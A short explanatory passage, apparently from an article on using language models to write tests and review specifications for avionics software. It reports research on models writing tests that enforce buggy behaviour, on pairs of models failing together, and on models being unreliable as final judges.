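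Zhao and colleagues had more success when they replaced the code in the request for tests with a model-written description of what the method was supposed to do. This produced fewer tests that enforced buggy behavior and more that exposed bugs. Adding the description without removing the buggy code didn't meaningfully reduce the problem. An avionics team should be able to do better still, because it already has written requirements and doesn't need a model to guess the intention from faulty code.

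The second system should also be a different model, and the team should choose it by measuring how often the two models fail together on work like the team's own. In Nogueira and colleagues' results, this overlap ranged from 0.80 for the least similar pair of models to 2.40 for the most similar, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce.

A third model could review the specifications. However, *Bridging Natural Language and Interactive What-If Interfaces via LLM-Generated Declarative Specifications* (2026) found that language models were useful for flagging suspicious specifications but unreliable as final judges, so an engineer still has to read the specifications that the model approves.
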